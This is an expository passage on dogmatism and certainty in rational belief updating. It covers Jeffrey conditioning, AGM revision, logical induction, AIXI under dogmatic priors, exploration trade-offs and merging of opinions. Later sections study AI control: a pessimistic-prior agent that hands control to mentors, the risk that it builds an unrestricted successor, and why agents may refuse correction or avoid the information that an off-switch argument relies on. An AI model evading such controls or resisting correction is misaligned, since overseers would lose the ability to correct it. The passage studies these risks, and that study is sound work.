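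The rule also keeps rigidity, because it assumes that the glance doesn't alter the last column of the table, and this assumption can fail. Jeffrey imagined drawing a jelly bean from a bag in which half the green beans are lime and half are mint. If mint is twice as common as lime among beans of the shade the agent sees, its credence in mint should be 2/3 rather than 1/2, even though it has become certain that the bean is green. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, generalizes Jeffrey's approach to such cases, so that learning E can change the agent's views about how E came to be true as well as whether it is true.

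### Radical probabilism and its costs

Jeffrey called his wider position radical probabilism. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, it rejects the ideas that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that only learning certainties can justify a change of belief. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey accepted that he wasn't a Bayesian if being one means updating by conditionalization.

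Demski keeps the first two of his five assumptions and drops the other three. The Dutch book argument for conditionalization assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will update. It shows that an agent with a predictable plan for updating should have a suitable one, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can't say beforehand how it would react. For example, a computer scientist shown a convincing proof that P = NP, which would overturn most of what the field expects, might need to go away and think. Demski takes such changes of mind seriously mainly because agents often improve their beliefs by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

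The agent's credence must still equal the average it expects its future credence to have; otherwise a bookmaker can exploit the difference by betting with the agent now and again later. Its credences must also settle down eventually, which conditionalization doesn't guarantee. Suppose an agent is certain that a fair coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. The evidence will return to an exact balance infinitely often, and each time it does, the next toss will move the agent's credence in one hypothesis from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4. Demski thinks a rational agent would eventually notice the pattern and stop changing its credence so much.

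Credences of 0 also persist. If an agent's present credence is 0, its expected future credence must also be 0. Since no credence can be negative, the agent must be certain that its credence will never become positive. Demski's radical probabilist therefore may not raise a credence of 0, though it may change its mind in almost any other way.

The drawback of this freedom is that, under Jeffrey's rule, the order in which evidence arrives can affect the agent's final credences, which it never does under conditionalization. In Demski's example, A and B each start at 50%, with a 30% credence that both are true, 30% that neither is, and 20% for each of the other two combinations. One experience then raises B to 60%, and a later one raises A to 60%.

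| Updates | Final credence in A | Final credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| B to 60%, then A to 60% | 60% | 61.5% |
| A to 60%, then B to 60% | 61.5% | 60% |
| A likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 for each, in either order | 61.9% | 61.9% |

The last row shows a remedy that Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both favoured. The agent decides how strongly the experience favours one side and multiplies its odds by that ratio, instead of fixing its final credence directly. Because the ratios are multiplied, the order of the experiences doesn't affect the result. The method is also useful for combining expert opinions. If a metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin for an artefact by 4 to 1 and an anthropologist's judgement favours an alien one by 2 to 1, together they favour Earth by 2 to 1, provided the two opinions are independent.

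Neither version determines the size of the ratio, so neither explains why a glance by candlelight should move the credence in green to 0.7 rather than 0.9. Demski concedes that explaining where updates come from is as large a problem for the radical probabilist as explaining where priors come from is for the dogmatic one. Because the ratio is left open, an agent can be stubborn without having extreme credences or breaking any rule. A believer who treats every contrary report as favouring the other side by 1.001 to 1 would need almost 7,000 such reports to shift the odds by a factor of 1,000. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that, on Jeffrey's view, someone can consistently regard probabilities as subjective and still call some probabilistic judgements better than others. Even if that is right, it doesn't give the believer a formula for the right ratio.

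### Giving up a credence of 1

Other approaches let an agent abandon its certainties. Suppose an archivist is certain that a letter dates from 1650, and so gives credence 0 to finding in its original ink a synthetic dye that nobody made before 1856. A laboratory then finds the dye. Conditionalization does not specify new credences in this case, so the archivist needs another rule for updating.

Popper functions supply one by taking conditional credences as basic, as in the dart example earlier. The archivist can have a credence of 1 that the letter is from 1650 and also a credence of 0.01 that it is from 1650 given that its ink contains the dye. When the archivist finds the dye, the credence in 1650 falls from 1 to 0.01. Lexicographic probabilities also allow this revision, using an ordered list of probability functions. The archivist uses the first function until an event occurs to which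 it gave probability 0, then switches to the next function that gave the event a positive probability. The later functions can also break ties between options with the same expected value under the first, so the agent can prefer a free ticket on an infinitely fine dart to no ticket.

Both methods produce an odd kind of open-mindedness. Suppose the archivist thinks an expert might call the letter a forgery, but probably won't. Each such report has positive probability, so ordinary conditionalization applies, and the archivist remains certain that the letter is genuine even after a thousand experts call it a forgery. Yet the archivist abandons that belief completely on finding a single dye. New beliefs can also become harder to revise than the original ones. If the archivist updates a Popper function in the simplest way, by adding "the ink contains the dye" to every condition, the dye becomes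 certain on any supposition. If the archivist later discovers that there was no dye, the function gives no sensible probabilities.

The AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, doesn't use degrees of belief. An agent accepts a set of sentences along with everything that follows from them. To accept a sentence that contradicts the set, it first removes enough beliefs to avoid the contradiction, then adds the new sentence and draws the consequences. The archivist believes that the letter dates from 1650, that nobody made the dye before 1856, and that the ink is original. To accept the laboratory's finding that the ink contains the dye, the archivist must give up at least one of these beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. The agent chooses by entrenchment, a ranking of its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up. AGM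 requires the agent to stay consistent and to give up no more than it must, but an agent whose creed is its most entrenched belief can satisfy the theory and always give up other beliefs instead. In the standard version, the agent must also accept whatever it learned last, which is a poor policy when the source is unreliable.

Timothy Williamson proposes that evidence can be lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the view that knowledge is the foundation of justified belief. On his account, the probability of a claim on an agent's evidence at any moment is its probability in a fixed initial distribution, conditional on everything the agent knows at that moment. Known facts therefore have probability 1, but only while the agent knows them.

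For example, an agent sees someone put one red ball and one black ball into a bag, then watches 20 random draws with replacement, all of them red. If "there is a black ball in the bag" remains part of the agent's evidence, the probability of that claim stays at 1. But suppose the run of reds destroys the agent's knowledge that there is a black ball, and the initial distribution gives odds of a million to 1 against the agent having mistaken a red ball for a black one. A run of 20 reds is 2^20 (slightly over a million) times more probable with two red balls than with one of each, so the probability of a black ball drops to about 0.49. After 30 reds, it would be about 0.001.

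This handles misreadings much better than permanent certainty does. Its weak point is deciding when the agent has stopped knowing. Williamson gives no formula for this, and he accepts that agents can't always tell what they know. A zealot will insist that the creed is knowledge and reason from it. On Williamson's view, the zealot is making a mistake if the creed is false, but may be unable to detect it.

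### Axioms and their consequences

Mathematicians can be certain that a theorem follows from some axioms without being certain that the axioms are true. They have made large revisions to their beliefs about which axioms are true, even though mathematics looks like the best case for fixed foundations because they derive theorems from axioms without observing the world.

Euclid's fifth postulate amounts to the claim that, through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one parallel to that line. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive it from his other assumptions. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri supposed that the postulate was false, hoping to reach a contradiction. He proved a series of strange theorems, then rejected the supposition as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. In the nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed the same kind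 of geometry in its own right, and later mathematicians used models to show that it is consistent if Euclid's is. Saccheri had most of the evidence for this geometry, but his confidence in the postulate kept him from accepting it.

Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms, but mathematicians gave up the belief that his was the only possible geometry. Whether physical space is Euclidean then became an empirical question, and according to general relativity, it isn't. About half of the deflection of starlight that Eddington's expeditions set out to measure in 1919 comes from the curvature of space.

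Gottlob Frege's case was worse, because his axiom turned out to be contradictory. Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic. His Basic Law V states that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. A concept's extension is roughly the set of things that fall under it, and in Frege's system the law guarantees that every concept has one. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Frege acknowledged the problem at once and suggested a repair in an appendix printed in 1903, but the repair also failed.

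Frege built much of his career on a system with explicit axioms, yet he gave up one of them after a letter showed that the system was contradictory. So having axioms didn't make him immovable. It may even have made it easier for him to change his mind, since the contradiction had to come from one of a few stated assumptions, and he had already remarked in 1893 that any dispute would probably concern the one he gave up.

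Some philosophers and logicians think that mathematicians should accept axioms partly for their consequences, much as physicists accept laws. Kurt Gödel suggested that an axiom could have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it even if it weren't self-evident. W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that no statement is immune to revision and that even a law of logic could be revised if that simplified science enough. Penelope Maddy, who has studied how set theorists defend their axioms, distinguishes intrinsic reasons, which appeal to the concept of a set, from extrinsic ones, which appeal to what an axiom achieves. Unlike Quine, she leaves the judgment to set theorists, who pursue mathematical goals and don't wait for physics to need their axioms.

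Extrinsic support can be expressed in terms of credences. If an axiom A implies C, then P(A | C) = P(A) / P(C). An agent with credence 0.3 in A and 0.5 in C that then confirms C should double its credence in A to 0.6. But an agent with credence 1 in A must also have credence 1 in C, so confirming C doesn't change its credence in A. An agent can therefore treat an axiom's consequences as evidence for it only if the agent isn't already certain of the axiom.

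The calculation assumes that the agent knew all along that A implies C. Real mathematicians have to discover such things, and ordinary probability theory can't represent these discoveries. An agent that obeys its laws must already have a credence of 0 in every contradiction, so an ideal Bayesian would never have believed Frege's axioms. Russell's letter contained no observation, and conditionalization can't explain why it should have changed anyone's mind.

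### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a theory of credences that change through thinking alone. Its example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The usual Dutch book standard is equally strict, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't in order to win for certain (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

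Their solution treats the reasoner as a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's credence in the sentence on that day. A theorem prover steadily adds to a list of proven sentences. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings, given what has been proven so far, grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The market is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader (one that runs in polynomial time) can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists.

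Their non-dogmatism theorem states that a sentence's price does not tend to 0 unless the axioms refute it, and does not tend to 1 unless they prove it. Suppose the axioms never refute a sentence but its price tends to 0. A trader with one dollar can buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on, halving the maximum price each time. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without bound, and each share might pay $1. The trader would then be exploiting the market, which can't happen with a logical inductor, so the price can't tend to 0. A similar argument, in which the trader sells shares as the price approaches 1, covers sentences that the axioms don't prove.

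A stronger version covers whole theories. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any list of statements that a computer can generate and that is consistent with the reasoner's axioms, the limiting credence that the whole list holds is above 0. This matters for infinite lists such as the standard axioms of set theory, because a reasoner that gave each axiom an independent 50% chance would give the whole list a probability of 0.

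These results are weaker than Cromwell's rule in that they concern only the limit. On any particular day, a logical inductor may give an unproven sentence a credence of 0 or 1. It remains a logical inductor even if we change its prices on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price to 0 on day 23. A trader can make only a finite profit from one day of absurd prices, and the criterion prohibits only unlimited profits. A conditionalizing agent, by contrast, could never raise its credences again after a day of zeros. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that becomes completely certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, and later corrects itself.

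Still, a logical inductor recovers by definition. A program that ruined its beliefs on day 23 and stayed stuck would not be a logical inductor, so the theorem doesn't protect an arbitrary system that suffers such damage. The theorem also gives no useful date for the recovery, and an agent that has to act on day 23 will act on the ruined beliefs. *Logical Induction*, the paper that introduced the algorithm, calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it uses its resources poorly and has poor guarantees about speed.

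The guaranteed distance from 0 can also be tiny. It halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that prints the sentence, so for a sentence that needs 100 bits it is a constant times about 10^-30. An agent may never see enough evidence to overcome a credence that low, in which case the agent is dogmatic in practice despite the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't protect against bad axioms. The market's prices converge to 1 for everything the theorem prover eventually proves, including the axioms it was given, so a logical inductor becomes certain of its own foundations in the limit. The guarantees assume that the axioms are consistent, so they would not apply if someone had supplied Basic Law V, which is inconsistent. A reasoner can postpone the commitment by starting from pure logic. It then gives the axioms of arithmetic, taken together, a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in the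 limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning the reasoner on those axioms yields a logical inductor for arithmetic.

Even after that step, the reasoner's credence that its axioms are consistent stays below 1, although its credence in each axiom goes to 1. This follows from the non-dogmatism theorem, because Gödel proved that consistent axioms for arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. But for any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows, the reasoner eventually becomes almost certain that no proof within the limit leads to a contradiction, well before it could check.

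## Resistance to evidence without explicit certainty

An agent's actions affect what it observes. If a belief keeps the agent away from the one observation that would refute it, the belief can last forever at a credence well below 1. This can happen even to a logical inductor, which keeps some credence for anything that its axioms don't refute.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

The clearest example involves AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses its actions to maximize expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight. Its prior gives positive weight to essentially every environment that a computer program could simulate, and more weight to environments with shorter programs. No computer could run AIXI, but it models what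 a learner with unlimited computing power could achieve.

A program's length depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing the language changes its total number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that nothing similar holds for an agent that acts.

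They start with any computable policy, meaning a rule that picks an action after every possible history, such as "always take the left-hand door". Call the ordinary universal prior ξ. Now imagine an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

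ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is any small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Dividing each by their total gives 1/(1 + ε) for the threat and ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary prior, so with ε = 0.01 the threat has about 99% of the weight. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight because the mixture still includes all of ξ, scaled down about a hundredfold.

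The agent's behaviour follows in four steps.

1. While the agent obeys the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 100 to 1 after any number of observations.
2. Obeying has the same expected value under both. Call it v, measured as an average reward between 0 and 1.
3. Disobeying is worth 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most 0.0099.
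4. The agent therefore obeys whenever v is above 0.01.

Suppose the left-hand door pays 0.05 at every step and the right-hand door would pay 1. Even if the ordinary part of the prior put almost all its probability on that payoff of 1, the agent would value the right-hand door at less than 0.01. It would therefore take the left-hand door forever and collect a twentieth of the reward available. If the threat is real, any reward after disobedience has probability 0, so a single positive reward from the right-hand door would reduce the threat's weight from 99% to zero. But the agent can't justify trying that door, because what it learns would be useless to it if the threat is real.

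A weaker threat can also be enough. If the threat has weight p, disobedience is worth at most 1 − p. At p = 0.5, an agent following a policy that yields a reward of 0.6 per step will never try an alternative that yields 1. This prior meets the definition of dogmatic, though few people would call a credence of one half dogmatic, because no evidence the agent will actually encounter can change what it does.

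However, the agent follows the policy because it expects more reward from doing so, not out of fanatical commitment. If v falls below ε, it expects to lose little by deviating and may do so. The agent can also still learn from evidence about the policy it follows. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value if the true environment is among its hypotheses. The guarantee doesn't cover actions the agent never takes.

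John Aslanides simulated the effect in *AIXIjs* (2017). His agent starts in the corner of a small maze and has a high credence, though less than 1, that the adjacent squares are traps. It loses 1 point for each step it waits, but would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap. The maze contains no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the entire run and never earns a positive reward.

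Leike and Hutter's construction is open to the objection that its prior is rigged. They agree that the programming languages behind it are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs be easy to translate between languages doesn't clearly help. With ε = 0.01, a program for the ordinary language needs at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, and the number of bits needed to translate in the other direction depends mostly on how complicated the policy is. Including a threat that protects a simple policy therefore takes fairly few bits. An agent can also explore too little without a rigged prior. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), cite Laurent Orseau's proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior will eventually act optimally, even on average over time, in every computable environment.

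One exception is worlds where the agent can always return to any earlier situation. If the agent also plans ever further ahead, it eventually acts optimally. These worlds have no inescapable hell, so a prior restricted to them can't include the threat of one.

The theorem also undermines Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score when the weights come from its own prior. But when they come from a different universal prior, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Under some choice of universal prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

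The problem can be worse for an agent that regards itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and that treat each action as evidence about which world they inhabit. Such an agent may obey because it takes disobedience as a sign that it lives in a world with poor rewards, even if it doesn't believe that disobedience causes a disaster. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy, some beliefs make exactly that policy look best.

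### The price of exploration

One remedy is to make the agent explore even when it expects exploring to be a bad idea. Lattimore's BayesExp agent acts like AIXI until the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, then spends a while seeking information regardless of reward. Its average performance converges to the optimum under any universal prior, including a dogmatic one.

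Peter Sunehag and Hutter use an optimistic agent, which plans as if the most rewarding environment it still considers possible were the real one. As long as a more rewarding hypothesis than the threat remains possible, the weight of the threat makes no difference, so the agent tries the right-hand door immediately.

Thompson sampling is less drastic. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current credences, acts for some time as though that environment were real, then draws again. With ε = 0.01, it draws from the ordinary prior about once in 101 draws. If every environment it might draw from that prior favours the right-hand door, it has a 50% chance of having tried the door after 70 draws. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike et al., 2016) proves that the method's expected performance converges to the optimum. It also proves that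 the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, approaches zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

That condition matters because an agent that tries everything will try things it can't undo. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, under mild assumptions, an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must eventually make every conceivable event either happen or become impossible to bring about. Since one of those events is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which for most agents would mean severe incapacitation. Such an agent can still be optimal in a rather empty sense, because once it is in a trap that it can't influence, every policy is equally good.

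Exploration can also be inefficient in safe environments. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared the agents in mazes with a hidden reward dispenser that pays out three times in four. Thompson sampling usually did worse than the plain Bayesian agent. It guessed a location for the dispenser, walked there and waited for a full planning period, although four steps without a reward are enough to make a dispenser on that square very unlikely. In the 50 runs that *AIXIjs* reports, Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before step 50. These agents used uniform priors, so the comparison doesn't show that Thompson sampling would do worse than an agent stuck in a corner.

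A cautious explorer can't rely on its own safety record either. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that AIXI becomes more confident that a risky world is safe the longer it survives there. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between a safe world and an identical-looking one that has a 1% chance of killing it at each step. After surviving 500 steps, it gives odds of about 150 to 1 that the world is safe. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the only strong evidence of danger would have been its own death, which it could not observe.

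### Using a pessimistic prior for safety

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use an agent's belief that disobedience might be heavily punished as a safety measure. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It acts on its own only while it expects a value above −1, and otherwise hands control to a mentor, which can be a human operator or a trusted program.

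A small credence in a very bad future is enough to trigger the handover. Suppose the agent assigns credence p to a future with a reward of −L at every step, and expects a perfect reward of 1 otherwise. Its expected value is (1 − p) − pL, which is at or below −1 whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, this threshold is 0.002.

The agent is suspicious of new situations for the same reason that the dogmatic prior keeps its weight. The universal prior includes programs that match the agent's history until some condition first occurs, and then give a reward of −L forever. Until then, no observation counts against such a program, and programs with simpler conditions have more weight. Ebtekar and Cohen derive from this that if a program of K bits can recognize a type of event, and L is at least 2^K times a certain constant, the agent acting for itself will never bring about that type of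 event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the program's length doubles the L required.

This agent escapes the Leike–Hutter trap because the mentors explore on its behalf. At step t, if no mentor is already in control, one takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and stays in control for a period that grows slowly with t. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step. The share of time that mentors are in control falls to zero, but slowly. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before it, the schedule in their theorem leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

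The safety guarantee depends on how good the mentors are. Because the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, its caution keeps it from being the first to achieve something simple to describe but beyond its mentors' abilities. It could also build a successor without the same restrictions, which the mentors might be unable to stop. The agent isn't computable, and so far the case for it rests on theorems rather than experiments. Still, the work makes it hard to condemn dogmatic priors in general, because an unexamined fear is useful when the feared action is dangerous and someone else can investigate it safely.

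### When the truth is missing from the model

AIXI can give the true hypothesis too little weight, and it can also leave the truth out of its hypotheses completely. Its hypotheses cover computable worlds, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI generally isn't among them. Game theorists call the difficulty of finding agents whose hypotheses include one another the grain of truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs classes of strategies that solve it for a wide range of games. Practical models have much smaller sets of hypotheses than AIXI and are very likely to omit the truth.

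An agent with a misspecified model has a credence of zero in the truth, like Lindley's scientist who assumed that the coin was fair. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed how such an agent's beliefs develop when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the agent's credence concentrates on those of its hypotheses that are closest to that distribution. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the log probability of an observation under the truth exceeds its log probability under the hypothesis.

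If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and an agent considers only two possibilities, 40% and 80%, the agent will in the long run become almost certain of 40%. Both are 20 points from the truth, but the divergence is about 0.081 for 40% and 0.105 for 80%. Each head favours 80% by 2 to 1, and each tail favours 40% by 3 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with exactly 600 heads, an agent that started with even odds would favour 40% by about 17 billion to 1. With 620 heads, which takes only a little luck, it would favour 80% by about 200,000 to 1. So for a long time, which false value the agent believes depends on chance, and it can be extremely confident in either one.

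If two hypotheses are exactly tied for closest, the agent's credence needn't settle on one of them. This happens to the agent in the previous section that watches a fair coin and considers only biases of 40% and 60%.

More evidence doesn't help, because it only shifts credence among the hypotheses on the list. Comparing the forecast of 40% heads with the observed 60% would reveal the problem, but conditionalization doesn't include that check. The agent also needs to be ready to drop a model, as Lindley recommended.

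### Merging of opinions

Bayesians often answer worries about priors by saying that evidence will eventually remove their influence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) proves the main theorem behind this claim. It concerns two agents who conditionalize on the same endless stream of data. If the first agent gives probability 0 to every event that the second does, then the first is certain that their forecasts of the entire future will become arbitrarily close. If the agents agree about which events have probability 0, both are certain of this.

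The condition is essential. Suppose Ben gives probability 0 to some event about the whole stream and Ann doesn't. According to Ann's own probabilities, if the event is true, her credence in it will almost certainly approach 1 as the data come in. Ben's will stay at 0, so their forecasts will end up as far apart as possible.

The condition can also hold in only one direction. Suppose Ben is certain that a coin is fair, while Ann has a credence of 0.01 that it is fair and spreads the other 0.99 evenly over all possible biases. Anything to which Ann gives probability 0 also has probability 0 for Ben, so Ben is certain that Ann's forecasts will converge to his. Ann has a credence of 0.99 that they won't. If the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, her forecast will approach 0.7 and Ben's will stay at 0.5. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two will agree, because its condition excludes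 the kind of disagreement that a dogmatist is most likely to have.

The theorem applies to any agent that gives the true hypothesis positive credence. Any event to which that agent assigns probability 0 also has true probability 0, so its forecasts will merge with the true probabilities. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and it covers only what the agent will observe. The obedient AIXI meets the condition. Its forecasts of life behind the left-hand door become excellent, but it still expects a bad outcome from opening the right-hand door, because the true and false hypotheses about that door make the same forecasts for an agent that never opens it.

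### Belot's objection

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians because they require an agent to be certain that it will eventually succeed, even where failure is in one sense typical.

For example, an agent observing an endless string of zeros and ones might wonder whether it is eventually all zeros. The agent gives half its credence to this possibility, divided so that every such string gets some, and the other half to the hypothesis that fair coin tosses generate the string. It is certain that its credence in "eventually all zeros" will converge to 1 if the string is eventually all zeros and to 0 if it isn't. But if a demon chooses the string, it can supply zeros until that credence is above 0.9, then coin-like data until it is below 0.1, and repeat this forever. The string is then not eventually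 all zeros, but the agent's credence that it is keeps rising above 0.9.

The agent gives probability 0 to the set of strings on which its credence fails to converge. Yet the demon can build such a string from any finite beginning, so no finite amount of data rules them out. By Belot's standard, which is topological rather than probabilistic, the strings on which the agent succeeds are exceptional. He concludes that a sensible agent would have some doubt about its own convergence, but that a Bayesian can't.

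Simon Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possibility*, replies that the worry largely goes away if we consider a large but finite number of observations. The agent is certain only about the infinite limit. It can still assign positive credence to being badly wrong after a million observations, or any other number it could actually make.

Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) points out that the theorems rely on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject that rule, which lets them doubt convergence as much as they like. However, most of probability theory uses the rule they give up.

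In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Jessi Cisewski and four colleagues, including Teddy Seidenfeld, instead criticize the standard of typicality. In the same topological sense, a typical infinite string of zeros and ones has no long-run frequency of ones, because the running frequency swings forever between values near 0 and near 1. An agent that gave high credence to everything typical would therefore be nearly certain that the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses never converges, which is hardly more modest.

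That reply seems to defeat the argument from typicality, but Belot is still right that the agent has an unearned certainty about itself. This certainty is much less harmful than Ben's certainty about the coin. The agent gives credence zero to sets of infinite strings, which no one will ever observe in full, and it can still change its credence in "eventually all zeros" whenever the data warrant it. Like the certainty of being calibrated in Dawid's theorem, though, this confidence is no evidence that the agent's model is good.

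### Overconfidence that spreads to other beliefs

Ben's false certainty gives him bad forecasts about one coin, but a false certainty can do more damage when the agent acts on it. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack show this in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018) with an agent that overestimates its ability and never reconsiders. The agent learns about an outside condition, such as demand for its product, and adjusts its effort accordingly. Because it is certain of its ability, it attributes disappointing results to low demand.

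In a made-up example of this mechanism, output equals ability plus demand, minus a penalty of 0.08 × (effort − demand)² for effort that doesn't match demand. True ability is 10 and true demand is 20, but the agent is certain that its ability is 13. It starts with the correct estimate of demand. To keep the arithmetic simple, each round lasts long enough for luck to average out, and the agent re-estimates demand from the latest round alone.

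| Round | Effort (= estimated demand) | Expected output | Actual output | New estimate of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 33 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 29.5 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 29.6 | 29.1 | 16.1 |
| In the limit | 15 | 28 | 28 | 15 |

The first disappointment leads the agent to underestimate demand by 2.5. The agent then cuts its effort below what actual demand warrants, which lowers output further, and it takes the lower output as more evidence of weak demand. Eventually it underestimates demand by 5, although it overestimates its ability by only 3. If the agent could not change its effort, its error would stay at 2.5 and its output at 30. Being able to respond to evidence therefore makes its beliefs less accurate and its output lower.

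Underconfidence does less harm in this model. An agent that is certain its ability is 7 ends up overestimating demand by 2.5 and produces 29.5. When it thinks demand is high, it works too hard, and the mismatch lowers output, which brings its estimate of demand back down.

Comparing forecasts with results would reveal the error of the agent that expects 40% heads from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but it doesn't help the overconfident agent once its beliefs have settled, because that agent expects an output of 28 and gets 28. It would have to try a different level of effort to find its error. At an effort of 20 it would produce 30, but it expects to produce only 26, so it sees no reason to try that level. Even if it did, it would raise its estimate of demand and leave its estimate of its ability unchanged, because it gives every other level of ability a credence of zero.

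## What certainty does to learning and to accepting correction

An agent that is certain of a creed may ignore its critics for much the same reason that the overconfident agent sticks to its level of effort. But indifference to evidence is only part of fanatical commitment, and agents can also refuse correction for reasons that have little to do with certainty.

### What evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the theorem for an agent that must pick one act from a finite list, either now or after learning which of several possible results has occurred. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of an act f, and EU(f | E) for its expected utility once the agent has learned result E. Then

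Σ P(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

where the sum runs over the possible results and each maximum runs over the acts on the list. The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, and the left-hand side is the value of learning first. The act that looks best now will still be on the list after every result, so an agent that simply ignored the result would do as well as before. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information.

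A test is worth nothing to an agent if the same act is best whatever the result. Suppose a plan gains 10 units if it works and loses 30 if it fails, doing nothing gains 0, and a free test is right 90% of the time. An agent with credence 0.8 that the plan will work expects 2 units from acting at once. If it runs the test and acts only on a favourable result, it expects 6.6, so the test is worth 4.6. An agent with credence 0.99 expects 9.6 units from acting at once. The test is worth nothing to this agent because it would go ahead even after an unfavourable result, which would lower its credence only to about 0.92.

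Running this test is worth nothing to an agent with credence 0.99 or to an agent with credence 1. Two independent tests together are worth about 0.14 units to the agent with credence 0.99, because it would stop if both came out unfavourable, but no number of tests is worth anything to the agent with credence 1.

Higher stakes make evidence more valuable to an uncertain agent. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, the single test would be worth 4,600 units to the agent with credence 0.8, and still nothing to the certain one. So an agent that cares enormously about a goal but has real doubts about its plan has a strong reason to investigate the plan. Certainty removes that reason, and this is probably the best argument for linking certainty with fanaticism. But the argument applies only to evidence about the claim itself, so a crusader who is certain that the cause is just still has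 every reason to find the best route.

Avoiding evidence doesn't show that an agent is certain, either. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent with doubts about its own updating can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. For example, an agent with credence 0.95 in the plan expects 8 units from acting at once and 8.4 from testing first. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that it will read the test result backwards, the expected value of testing first drops to 7.96, so it should skip the test.

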